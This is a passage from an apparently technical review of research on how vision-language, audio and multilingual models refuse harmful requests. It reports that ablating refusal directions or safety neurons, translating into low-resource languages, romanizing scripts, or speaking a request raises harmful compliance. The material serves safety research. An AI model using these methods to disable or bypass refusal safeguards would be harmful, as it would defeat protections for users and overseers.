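where α sets the size of the correction. Suppose a question alone gives (6, 2), the same question with a blank image gives (1, 5), and with a photograph it gives (2, 5). If α is 1, the corrected vector is (2, 5) + (5, −3) = (7, 2). This is close to the text-only vector but keeps the difference between the photograph and the blank image, (1, 0). Correcting the last token at every layer in this way reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's unsafe rate from 61.5% to 3.2%. Its scores on two general tests fell by about two points each.

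The correction worked largely because it returned the activation to nearly its text-only value, and the model already refused the text-only prompts. All the harmful content was in the typed text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a harmful picture can trigger refusal.

Newer models are also much less sensitive to the mere presence of an image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* reports that adding a blank image to harmful typed requests lowered refusal by at most 7.4 points in ten recent models and raised it by 10 points in Qwen3-VL-2B.

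### Subtracting the average image

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* tries using the text refusal direction itself on pictures. The researchers derived the direction from about 100 harmful and 100 harmless typed instructions. They then asked three models to caption safe and unsafe pictures, and amplified each activation's component along that direction. At most layers, this made the models refuse unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, but it also caused many wrongful refusals. When the researchers amplified the component at layer 10 of Gemma 3 4B, it refused 96.4% of the safe pictures.

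In Gemma 3, the activations for both safe and unsafe pictures had a large positive component along the refusal direction, so amplifying that component pushed the model towards refusing all of them. The researchers averaged the activations for 128 randomly coloured images to estimate what pictures have in common regardless of content, then subtracted this average from the activation for each real picture.

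Suppose the refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8), as in the first section's example, and the coloured images average (6, 3). A safe photograph gives (5, 2) and an unsafe one gives (8, 5). Their components along the refusal direction are 4.6 and 8.8, both positive. Subtracting the coloured images' average from each photograph's vector leaves (−1, −1) and (2, 2). The safe photograph's component is now negative, at −1.4, while the unsafe one's is still positive, at 2.8.

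The two components are 4.2 apart both before and after the correction, because subtracting the same vector from both can't change the gap. The correction therefore sets a sensible zero point but adds no new information about safety. The paper measures separation by cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of each vector. In the example, the difference in cosine similarity rises from 0.08 to 1.98 although the gap stays the same, so part of the improvement the paper reports may come from the choice of measure.

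The finished method, MARS, makes no change if a picture's corrected component is negative and otherwise pushes the activation towards refusal. The length of the push is the distance to the nearer of two averages, one for accepted typed requests and one for refused ones. Calculating this distance and choosing the layer require no harmful pictures. The researchers tested MARS on five models and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

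| Model | Unsafe pictures refused, unaltered model | Unsafe pictures refused, MARS | Safe pictures refused, MARS | Safe pictures refused, MARS without the subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% | 43.3% | 1.3% | 4.0% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% | 68.1% | 7.3% | 99.2% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 11.2% | 70.4% | 10.3% | 63.9% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% | 78.5% | 2.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% | 51.1% | 0.6% | 5.3% |

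Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as 128. The method also raised refusal of unsafe videos paired with harmless typed prompts, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL3.5. However, it sharply reduced Qwen3.5's accuracy on a general test of questions about images, from 50.8% to 38.2%, while the other four models lost no accuracy on that test.

These results show that a direction learned from text can make a model refuse pictures, and that a picture's position along it gives some information about whether the picture is safe. They don't show that unaltered models use this direction to refuse pictures. The unaltered models refused at most 0.5% of the safe pictures. This was true even of Gemma 3, where safe pictures had a large component along the direction, so a large component is not enough to trigger refusal. Perhaps images also change something else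 that the mechanism needs, which would fit the 2024 explanation.

### Words in the question and words in the picture

To find out what triggers refusal without any steering, researchers have to vary the picture and the typed words separately. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* does this with 472 harmful intents, chosen because at least eight of its ten models refused them as plain text. Each intent appears with three typed queries: the harmful request itself, an unrelated harmless question, and a neutral request for the steps of whatever activity the picture shows. Each query appears with eight image conditions: no image, a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, a harmful image, and the harmful request written out as an image in three styles. The 24 combinations per intent give about 11,300 tests per model.

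Typed words had the largest influence on refusal, as the first section described. The full results also suggest that many refusals of harmless questions paired with harmful pictures had little to do with harm. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 18.6% of harmless questions when the picture was harmful and 18.4% when it was an ordinary photograph. For Gemma-4-31B, the figures were 17.4% and 19.2%. The models may have declined because the questions were unrelated to the pictures. The gap was largest in Qwen3-VL-32B, which refused 24.8% with harmful pictures and 8.8% with ordinary photographs.

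The neutral query is more informative because any harm comes only from the picture. All ten models refused more often when the picture contained the written request than when it showed a harmful scene. InternVL3.5-8B refused 89.2% of the written requests and 57.8% of the scenes, while GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused 61.7% of the written requests and 10.4% of the scenes.

The researchers propose that the model reads the words in the picture, which activates the refusal mechanism it learned from text. A photograph contains no words, so the model has to recognise the harm from the scene. The refusal rates fit this explanation. Seven of the ten models refused requests written in an image at a rate within five points of their rate for the same requests typed without an image.

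However, a written request in an image also makes the user's purpose clear, which a photograph often does not. A photograph of a person holding a knife could show a crime or a cooking lesson. Because the two kinds of image differ both in whether they contain words and in how clearly they show intent, comparing them can't show which difference matters. One test would be to ablate the refusal mechanism learned from text and see whether refusal of requests written in images falls as much as refusal of typed requests.

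Changing the typed words greatly reduces refusal even when the harmful pictures stay the same. In a separate experiment, *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* replaces harmful typed instructions with a neutral request to explain the activity in the picture. Refusal fell from 89.4% to 17.2% in Molmo2 and from 94.7% to 62.0% in Qwen3-VL. Some of the harmful content in the pictures was written text, so words in an image did not fully make up for the missing typed ones.

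### Image information can be present but unused

A model may register what a harmful picture shows and still answer, as it may with a typed request. Research on harmless questions shows how a model can leave image information unused. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-v1.6-7B and Phi-3-Vision on ordinary questions about images, with and without an instruction to abstain if the answer was uncertain or not clearly visible. On one set of questions, the instruction raised abstention from 0% to 32% in Qwen3-VL, from 0% to 13% in LLaVA and from 7% to 44% in Phi-3. Although the models were not refusing on grounds of harm, we can ask the same question of these abstentions, which is whether the model had the information it needed.

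The researchers measured the picture's influence at each layer by corrupting it and recording how far the score of the answer's first token changed:

V = z(original image) − z(corrupted image)

V showed that the picture still influenced the models when they abstained. But the first token of an abstention is part of the abstention, so this result shows that the picture affected how the model began its reply, not that the model had worked out the correct answer.

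Steering gave more direct evidence. Gupta and Chakraborty took the difference between the mean activations for abstentions and answers, and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. On the same questions, Qwen3-VL's abstentions fell from 32% to 9%. Correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and wrong ones from 5% to 10%, so most of the recovered answers were right. Steering worked best in late layers.

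On POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture, the recovered answers were much worse. Abstentions fell from 56% to 1%, while correct answers rose by 27 points and wrong ones by 30, which is about what guessing would produce. Some of those abstentions may have been justified, or the steering may have damaged the model's ability to answer correctly.

The models therefore had usable image information in at least some of the cases where they abstained, but a written instruction stopped them from using it. None of these pictures was harmful, so it is still uncertain how often a model recognises danger in a picture and answers anyway.

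### Looking for safety neurons in both routes

The ten-model study also searched for the neurons behind refusal, once with typed requests and once with pictures. It defines a neuron as any single number in the MLP's two input branches or in the output of attention at a given layer. The search with pictures also covered the MLP's output. Each model has roughly a million candidate neurons.

The researchers first used probes to narrow the list of neurons. They trained the probes on harmful prompts that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered, then kept the neurons whose activations differed unusually strongly between the two groups. This left 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and the researchers ran a causal test on up to 500 of them.

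In that test, the researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average on harmless prompts and measured how much the probability of opening with a refusal fell across 250 harmful prompts. They compared this drop with the drops for 300 control neurons and adjusted the threshold for the number of tests. They then fixed the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeated the search twice, to find any that self-repair had hidden. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they found 76, 22 and 7 text neurons in the three rounds.

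The text search used 900 harmful and 900 harmless requests. The image search used 2,417 harmful pictures and as many safe ones, each paired with the same neutral request. The image search found between 0 and 9 visual neurons per model, compared with 48 to 130 text neurons.

The visual count was zero for both GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Gemma-4-31B. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused only 5.7% of the harmful pictures, so there was almost no refusal to locate. Gemma-4-31B refused more than 90%, so its zero count is much better evidence that its refusal of pictures doesn't depend on a few strong neurons.

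In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search found one visual neuron. Ablating it lowered refusal by 40 points on held-out pictures from the same collection but had no effect on pictures from the crossed experiment. The paper suggests that such neurons respond to surface features of the collection, which came mostly from a single dataset. If so, this neuron is part of a narrow mechanism and is not evidence that visual refusal is spread widely. The search could also have missed a spread-out mechanism, because it tested neurons one at a time and each one's effect might have been too small to pass the test.

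### Removing the text neurons also weakens refusal of pictures

The most direct test of whether pictures reach the text mechanism is to ablate all of a model's text neurons together. Averaged over the ten models, this lowered refusal by 43 points for harmful typed requests and by 20 points for harmful pictures with the neutral query.

| Model | Typed requests refused before | Change | Harmful pictures refused before | Change |
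|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 84.8% | −72.0 | 62.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 98.3% | −11.1 | 89.2% | −14.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 98.3% | −8.0 | 93.4% | −32.7 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 89.3% | −48.9 | 55.4% | −24.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.4% | −26.7 | 89.1% | −26.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 72.5% | −65.0 | 10.4% | +0.2 |

Refusal of pictures fell in nine of the ten models. The exception, GLM-4.1V, had refused few pictures to begin with. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the neurons found with text mattered more for pictures than for typed requests. Harmful pictures therefore seem to reach at least part of the mechanism that refuses text. A comparison with random sets of neurons of the same size would strengthen this conclusion.

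Ablating the visual neurons changed refusal of typed requests by about one point on average. For harmful pictures, the change ranged from a 6.9-point fall to a 24.0-point rise, so these neurons don't consistently act as a safeguard.

Without the text neurons, the models' average refusal rate for harmful pictures fell from about 65% to about 45%, so more than two thirds of the refusals remained. These may depend on text neurons that the search missed or on a separate response to images.

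The text neurons also have different effects in different models. On typed requests, the researchers compared the fall in refusals, judged from the full answer, with the fall in stock refusal phrases. In GLM-4.1V, refusals fell nearly twice as much as stock phrases, which suggests that the neurons affect the decision to refuse. In Qwen3.5-9B, refusals fell only about a tenth as much as stock phrases, so the neurons there mostly control the wording.

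### Five directions or fifty?

The study also claims that about five directions capture text refusal, while visual refusal requires at least fifty. To test this, the researchers found the directions that best separate harmful from safe activations at one layer, removed different numbers of them and counted stock refusal phrases in the model's responses. They give the fullest results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with random directions as a baseline. The figures below are changes in refusal rate, in percentage points.

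| Directions removed | Typed requests | Random baseline | Pictures | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 |

For typed requests, the effect does level off after five directions, but it reaches only five points. The model still refused nearly every request it had refused before, so these five directions can't be what makes it refuse typed requests. As with probes, a direction can separate the two kinds of prompt without affecting the output.

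For pictures, the effect grows from 30 points with one direction to 53 with fifty, but much of that growth also appears with random directions. Subtracting the effect of random directions leaves 25 points for one direction, 22 for five and 28 for fifty. The net effect of one direction is therefore almost as large as that of fifty, so these results give little evidence that visual refusal needs fifty.

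The results from the other models are inconclusive. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the effect on pictures grew from 7 points with five directions to 42 with fifty, which fits the claim better, but there is no random baseline for that model. In GLM-4.1V, five text directions lowered refusal by 48 points and fifty by 52, as one would expect if a few directions carried text refusal, but the model refused too few pictures for a visual comparison. The evidence for a difference in the number of neurons is therefore much stronger than for a difference in the number of directions.

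### Neurons shared by text, images and sound

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, appear to contradict the finding that so few neurons respond to visual harm. They looked for safety neurons that work for text, images and audio in models that accept all three. Their neurons are entries in the longer list of numbers inside each MLP, and each one gets the score

importance = |average activation| × length of its output vector

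A neuron with an average activation of 0.5 and an output vector of length 4 scores 2. For each type of input, the researchers took the highest-scoring 3% of neurons in every layer on harmful prompts and discarded those that were also in the top 3% on harmless ones. They defined the shared set as the neurons that remained on all three lists.

They tested this shared set of neurons by masking it in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and VITA-1.5. The attack success rate, averaged over several combinations of text, images and audio, rose from 29.1% to 45.2% in Qwen and from 27.7% to 46.5% in VITA. Masking the same number of random neurons in each layer raised the rate by about one percentage point. Masking the shared set left accuracy on a general test almost unchanged.

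On a benchmark that combines text and images, masking every neuron on the image list raised the attack success rate by 29.4 points in Qwen, and masking only the shared neurons raised it by 22.4 points. In VITA, the increases were 17.7 and 16.8 points. The shared neurons therefore accounted for most of the image list's effect in both models.

Training gave similar results. When Yu and colleagues trained only the shared neurons to produce safe answers, the average attack success rate in Qwen fell from 29.1% to 4.6%. Training a random set of the same size lowered it to 21.0%. The random set helped, as it had in the editing experiments, but the choice of neurons mattered too.

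An earlier study, *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2026), used almost the same method and also found a large overlap. It compared requests in which the harm was mainly in the picture with requests in which it was mainly in the text. Within each of ten languages, 70% to 80% of the safety neurons in Qwen3-VL-8B were the same for both kinds of request. Masking the safety neurons raised the attack success rate from 30.7% to 51.2% for harm in pictures and from 19.6% to 58.4% for harm in text.

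Shi and colleagues also found that training neurons identified with text requests lowered the attack success rate for pictures by 45% on average, and training neurons identified with pictures lowered the rate for text by 60%. This is weaker evidence that text and pictures share a refusal mechanism than it seems, because in their main comparison, training random neurons lowered the attack success rate for pictures from 30.7% to 7.7%, almost as low as the 6.2% reached by training the selected ones. The two papers also have several authors in common and use the same benchmark, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

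### How far the studies disagree

The ten-model study and Shi and colleagues both examined the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3-VL. The ten-model study found 92 text neurons and 3 visual ones, while Shi and colleagues found a large overlap. The difference therefore more likely comes from the methods than from the choice of model.

| | *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* | Yu and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
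|---|---|---|---|
| Where they looked | MLPs and attention | MLPs | MLPs |
| How a neuron qualifies | Replacing it alone lowers the chance of refusal | Among the most important 3% on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones | Same rule |
| Text added to harmful prompts during the search | None | An instruction to refuse | An instruction to refuse |
| Pictures used in the search | Mostly real photographs | Taken from a safety benchmark | Pictures with harm mainly in the image or mainly in the text |
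| Main finding | 48–130 text neurons, 0–9 visual ones | A shared set that affects every type of input | 70–80% overlap between image and text |

The studies' different selection rules can produce both results in the same model. Suppose 500 neurons each add 0.1 percentage points to the probability of refusing a harmful picture. The effect of replacing any one of them would be too small to detect, so the ten-model study would find no visual neurons. Masking all 500 would lower the probability by 50 percentage points. The other two studies mask large groups, so they could detect such a mechanism.

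However, their estimates of overlap are probably too high because of the written instruction. Yu and colleagues told the model that each harmful prompt was unsafe and that it should refuse, but added nothing to the harmless prompts. They used the instruction because jailbreak prompts alone often fail to activate a model's safety behaviour. But a neuron that only responds to the instruction would appear on the text, image and audio lists for harmful prompts and be absent from the lists for harmless ones. Shi and colleagues used a similar instruction, so the same problem affects their overlap figure.

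This objection applies less to the masking results, because the researchers describe using the instruction in the search and in preparing training data, not in the safety tests. But Yu and colleagues tested the models partly on images that combined a generated scene with written keywords. If the models read those words, masking text neurons would weaken refusal of the images even if the scenes alone never triggered refusal. Repeating the experiment with photographs that contain no words would show how much of the effect depends on reading.

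All three studies found that some neurons affect refusal of both text and images. In the ten-model study, these are the text neurons whose removal also lowered refusal of harmful pictures. The studies disagree about what else is involved in refusing a picture. To resolve this, researchers could repeat Yu and colleagues' search in Qwen3-VL-8B without the instruction to refuse, then mask the resulting neurons together with the 92 text neurons from the ten-model study. If the model still refused wordless harmful photographs, it would probably have a visual safeguard that neither method has found.

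## Is a request refused alike when it is spoken or in another language?

A spoken or translated request expresses harm in words, as a typed English one does, so it may reach the model's refusal mechanism more easily than a photograph does. The model can still fail to refuse, as it can with typed English, because it doesn't recognize the harm or because it recognizes it and answers anyway. It may also fail to refuse because it doesn't understand the request at all.

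### Spoken requests and the text backbone

Foo and Lee wanted to know whether audio models refuse harmful speech through the speech front end or the text model behind it. They took 588 harmful requests from three text benchmarks and paired each with a harmless one on the same subject. For example, a request for malware was paired with a question about how security teams contain it. A synthetic voice read them all aloud. In the main test, they used some categories of harm to fit the direction that separates harmful from harmless clips, then removed that direction on 238 pairs from four other categories, including drugs and fraud.

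For Qwen2.5-Omni, removing the direction at different places changed the refusal margin G (the model's lean towards opening with a refusal) as follows.

| Where the direction was removed | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Interface, one direction | −0.013 |
| Interface, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Random directions changed the margin by at most 0.02 at any of these sites. So the margin depends on a direction in the middle and later layers of the backbone, and hardly at all on the directions tested at the interface.

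The interface result is limited because Foo and Lee averaged each clip's vectors over time before fitting the directions, so they could have missed a signal that depends on the order of the sounds. Zeroing the encoder's output lowered the margin by 4.7 on 16 clips, which confirms that the model uses the audio. Perhaps harm becomes detectable only after the backbone has computed what a sentence means. Typed requests also enter the backbone as separate token vectors, and their refusal depends largely on later layers too.

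To find out whether speech and text share a direction, the researchers typed the same requests into the backbone and fitted a second direction. Removing this text direction at layer 16 while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction. Removing the speech direction while the model processed typed requests had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction.

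The cosine similarity of the two directions is 0.76, so they are far from identical. If we remove the text direction from a unit vector along the speech direction, the length that remains is

√(1 − 0.76²) ≈ 0.65

About two thirds of the average difference between harmful and harmless speech, measured by length, therefore remains after the removal but has almost no effect on the margin. This remainder may reflect features of the clips that refusal doesn't depend on.

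All the clips were word-for-word readings of text prompts, so the transfer might have relied on shared wording. On another 47 clips with paraphrased requests, the effect was still 75% as large. The model may also turn speech into something like an internal transcript and refuse that, much as vision-language models seem to refuse words they read in a picture. In that case the result would not extend to harm conveyed by tone of voice. Foo and Lee tested three more synthetic voices but no human recordings.

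Harm can already be read at layer 8, but removing the direction there had little effect. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01. Later layers may compensate when the direction is removed only at layer 8, which is called self-repair. But layers 14 and 15 have large effects of their own, so the joint result doesn't show whether self-repair occurs.

The effect also depends on which harmless prompts are used. With naturally worded ones, it shrinks to −1.79 at layer 16. As a control, Foo and Lee fitted directions that separate one set of harmless prompts from another. Across eight such splits, removing the direction changed the margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, so a difference unrelated to harm can occasionally have an effect as large as 1.79.

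The other four models also depended far more on backbone layers than on any interface tested. Their written output after the removal varied much more.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | G before removal | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 6.85 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral | 60% | 4.08 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 2.97 | −4.22 | 24% |
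| Ultravox | 83% | 13.12 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 8.18 | −6.03 | 0% |

Ultravox and DeSTA2.5 started with the largest margins, and both still lean towards refusal after the change is subtracted. This would explain why they kept refusing, although the margins and the changes come from separate runs. Voxtral and Audio Flamingo 3 refused too few harmful requests to meet a standard that Foo and Lee had set in advance. Foo and Lee also fitted and tested the direction for Audio Flamingo 3 on the same prompts, so its change in G is not comparable with the others.

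### Speech directions that made models less safe

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SARSteer*, seem to find the opposite. They argue that directions fitted on speech are unreliable, because adding them to two audio models let more harmful requests through. They fitted the directions on 100 pairs of similarly worded spoken requests, such as how to make a fake bank statement and how to obtain an official one.

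| Direction added | Attack success rate, Qwen2-Audio | Attack success rate, Kimi-Audio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 15.6% |
| From harmful speech to harmless speech | 84.0% | 72.4% |
| From answered to refused harmful speech | 90.8% | 30.7% |
| Derived from a written refusal | 10.8% | 10.0% |

Foo and Lee's results would predict the rise with the harmful-to-harmless direction, because this is the usual refusal direction with its sign reversed. Adding it to a harmful request makes the input to later layers resemble that of a harmless request, so the model should refuse less. Foo and Lee added the speech direction to harmless clips with the usual sign, and the margin rose by 7.24. The result in *SARSteer* therefore suggests that the speech direction does affect refusal and that the paper used the wrong sign.

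The direction from answered to refused requests should have increased refusal, and it is unclear why it didn't. It may be a poor estimate, because the researchers had at most 100 harmful clips to divide into two groups, and the requests a model refuses may also differ in topic from those it answers.

Lin and colleagues have a different explanation, based on a two-dimensional map of Qwen2-Audio's activations. Harmful and harmless typed requests overlap in early layers and separate later, while spoken ones are separate from the start. The team concludes that speech offers no usable path from one group to the other. However, the map was made with t-SNE, which mainly preserves which points are close neighbours, so a gap on it is weak evidence about steering.

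To find the direction that worked, the researchers left the speech unchanged and added the sentence "I cannot assist with that" to the typed instruction that came with it. They took the resulting change in activations and removed the main directions in which harmless requests vary. With this direction, the average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless ones not refused rose from 70% to 80% in Qwen2-Audio and from 61% to 89% in Kimi-Audio. Both models could therefore refuse many of the harmful spoken requests they had been answering, so a lack of understanding can't be the only problem.

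### How large is the gap between speech and text?

Aloufi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security*, gave Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-multimodal 1,400 harmful requests, both typed and read by a synthetic voice. They checked for understanding directly, using a judge model to discard answers that had missed the point of the question. Of the spoken requests that remained, Qwen2-Audio refused 46.2% and answered 11.4% unsafely, while Phi-4 refused 50.0% and answered 9.9% unsafely. Most of the other replies were harmless but were not refusals.

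The measured decline in safety from text to speech was about 31% for Qwen2-Audio and 22% for Phi-4. The gap is therefore unlikely to come only from misheard requests. The exact figures are less certain, because a human expert agreed with the judge's safety labels on only 68% of the answers checked.

*VoxSafeBench* (2026) finds that models refuse harmful requests almost as often in speech as in text, so speech does not always weaken refusal. Gemini models refused more often when they heard the request than when they read it, and Gemini-3-Pro refused 92.1% of harmful requests in clean audio. Privacy was an exception, since even the strongest model leaked far more private information in response to speech than to text.

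These differences could arise even if speech and text share a direction in the backbone, because speech could produce a smaller component along it in some models. The model would then understand the request and be able to refuse, but the signal would be too weak to trigger a refusal. The behavioural tests can't show whether the signal is weak because the model detects less harm or because the link from harm to refusal is weaker.

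### One refusal direction in fourteen languages

The strongest evidence that languages share a refusal mechanism comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated 572 harmful prompts into 13 languages and tested models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families. As the models answered in each language, they removed a refusal direction that had been fitted on English prompts.

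Removing the refusal direction sharply raised compliance with harmful requests in every language. Directions fitted on German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well in the three models tested, bringing compliance to around 90% or more in most languages. Adding a direction instead brought compliance close to zero in most languages. The directions for different languages were roughly parallel, and in Llama-3.1-8B they matched best at around layer 12.

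In Yoruba, by contrast, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 82.9% of the harmful prompts before any intervention, Qwen2.5-7B with 74.0% and Gemma-2-9B with 56.6%. In a test that added the English direction to Gemma, its compliance rate fell from 58% to 28%. Gemma can evidently refuse in Yoruba when the signal is strong enough, but the prompts alone often don't produce a strong enough signal.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the signal is weak because models separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly outside English. They measured this with the silhouette score, which compares each activation's distance from its own group with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means clean separation, and 0 means the groups overlap. The results for Llama-3.1-8B are below.

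| Language | Harmful prompts answered | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the best separation between harmful and harmless prompts and the lowest compliance with harmful ones, but this pattern does not hold across the other languages. Yoruba has a higher separation score than German, although Llama answered over 20 times as many harmful prompts in Yoruba. The researchers attribute Yoruba's higher score to its harmful prompts forming a compact group. The score depends on how tightly each group clusters as well as on the distance between the groups, and it does not measure whether they differ along the refusal direction. A request's position along that direction should matter more, and the harmful prompts that were answered did lie between the refused harmful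 prompts and the harmless ones.

### Weak harm signals in low-resource languages

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) examined this weakness in more detail, using a benchmark of 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages. Each harmful prompt has a harmless counterpart of similar structure and length. They grouped the languages into four tiers by how much training data is available, from English and Spanish in tier 1 to Yoruba and Zulu in tier 4. Every prompt appears in four versions: fully translated, translated only where the harmful and harmless prompts differ, written in another script, and translated back and forth by machine.

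With full translations, Llama-3.1-8B's attack success rate rose from about 8% in tier 1 to more than 70% in tiers 3 and 4. The tier 4 average was close to 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen2.5-7B and 35% for Aya-Expanse-8B, a model designed for many languages. Refusal dropped most sharply between tiers 2 and 3. Llama mostly refused in 75% of the combinations of language and version in tier 2, but in 31% in tier 3.

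Script mattered, as did the amount of training data. Aya's attack success rate in Korean was 14% for ordinary translations and 98% for prompts written in Latin letters. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so converting it to Latin script should hardly change it, but Qwen's attack success rate in Gaelic was 90% for the translations and 0% for the converted prompts. An error in preparing or scoring the prompts seems a more likely explanation than an effect of script.

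The scoring also makes it hard to tell whether the models understood the requests. Ifebi and colleagues translated the answers back into English and counted every answer that a judge model did not label a refusal as a successful attack. They excluded answers that were very short or in an unexpected language, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood request would still count. Llama's 100% rate in Yoruba may therefore include many confused, useless answers. A comprehension check like the one used for speech would show how many.

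To look for the failure inside the models, the researchers trained probes to separate harmful from harmless prompts in each language. The chance that a probe ranked a harmful prompt above a harmless one was at least 0.85 in tiers 1 to 3, but in late layers it fell towards 0.5, the level of guessing, for Yoruba and Zulu. The researchers conclude that in tier 3 a harm signal is usually present in the models but too weak to trigger refusal. In tier 4, the signal is lost for some languages.

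The tier 3 conclusion is uncertain because the prompts in each pair differ mainly in the harmful phrase. A probe could succeed by learning telltale words, as in the early Olmo checkpoints. A better test would train the probe on English and apply it to Swahili.

The closest result comes from a search for directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in both English and other languages. The best direction worked across many languages, but the gap between harmful and harmless prompts along it was close to zero for tier 4 languages and Swahili. So in Swahili, which had some of the highest attack success rates, the models may not represent harm in the form that refusal depends on. The other directions had little or no effect outside English, so the part of refusal shared across languages seems close to one-dimensional.

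Ifebi and colleagues also report that the probes' directions for English and tier 4 languages are almost perpendicular, at 85° to 90°. Even for tier 1 languages, the angles are 40° to 65°. Noise may explain part of these angles, because each probe was trained on a few hundred pairs, while each activation contains thousands of numbers. Measuring the angle between two English probes trained on different prompts would show how much noise contributes.

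### Do languages share safety neurons?

Zhao and colleagues found safety neurons in under 1% of the weights and compared these neurons across English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. The sets for different languages typically overlapped by less than 30%, and the researchers concluded that safety does not transfer between languages.

A model can have different refusal neurons for different languages and still share one refusal direction. Suppose one neuron responds to harmful requests in Thai and another to harmful requests in Italian, and both write to the residual stream along the direction (0.6, 0.8). Zeroing the Thai neuron stops refusals only in Thai, but removing the direction from the stream stops them in both languages.

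A small overlap can also have a large effect. In *Safety Kernel*, Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the individual numbers in the outputs of MLP matrices. For each of six languages, they selected the 5,000 that responded most distinctively to unsafe prompts, then kept only those common to all six. These made up 21% of each language's set in Qwen3-8B and 27% in Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rates below are averages over the six languages.

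| Set to zero | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.4% | 26.5% |
| Random group, same size as the shared one | 17.6% | 24.2% |
| Shared group | 69.1% | 71.6% |
| Each language's full set | 76.8% | 76.4% |

The shared group accounts for about 90% of the full set's effect. But the attack success rate may be near its ceiling, in which case zeroing a different fifth of the full set might have almost as large an effect. Zeroing only the neurons outside the shared group would test this.

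The shared neurons seem to matter less in attention. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) zeroed attention neurons in the same two models and tested them on the same benchmark. Zeroing each language's full set raised the attack success rate by 32.6 points in Qwen and 36.0 in Llama. Zeroing only the neurons shared with English raised it by 11.9 and 5.7 points in the other languages. That is about a third of the full effect in Qwen and a sixth in Llama, though Zhang and colleagues call the two effects comparable.

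This may be because attention has to pick out harmful words, which differ between languages, while later MLPs respond to a meaning that languages share. That is only a guess, since the two papers also use different selection methods. Similarity between languages may matter too. Shi and colleagues found that safety neurons identified in German transferred better to French and Spanish than those identified in Chinese.

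Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026), in *When Safety Speaks a Language*, find that the amount of sharing also depends on the layer and the model. In each of eight languages, they used sparse autoencoders to find the five features that best predicted harmful answers and the five that best predicted harmless ones. In Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, languages shared the most features in the middle layers, although the features predicted safety best in late layers. English shared the fewest in late layers, which seems to conflict with the success of English refusal directions. But Wang and colleagues took their Llama direction from around layer 12 of 32, where sharing is greater, and five features are a small part of what a layer represents.

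When two languages share features, editing those features to reduce harmful answers can also change the language of the answers. At layer 19, Upadhyaya and Sikdar removed the Vietnamese features linked to harmless answers and replaced those linked to harmful answers with their Chinese counterparts. Harmful answers fell by 2 to 6 points across the three models. In Llama, where the Vietnamese and Chinese features had little in common, the answers stayed in Vietnamese. In Qwen2.5-7B, where the features were very similar, the share of lines in Vietnamese fell by 61 points.

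## Do other architectures keep refusal in a different place?

Most of the models discussed so far pass every token through the same attention heads and the same MLP in each layer. Many newer models split the MLP into parts and send each token through only some of them, and a few models don't use attention. Either change could affect where refusal sits.

### Experts and routers

In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one. A small component called the router scores every expert for each token, and only the highest-scoring experts process that token. The layer then adds a weighted mixture of their outputs to the residual stream:

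output = Σ gₑ × MLPₑ(x), summed over the selected experts

The weight gₑ is larger for experts with higher scores. GPT-OSS 20B has 32 experts in each of its 24 layers and selects four for each token, so it uses 3.6 billion of its 20.3 billion parameters at a time. Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 also use this design, according to *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026).

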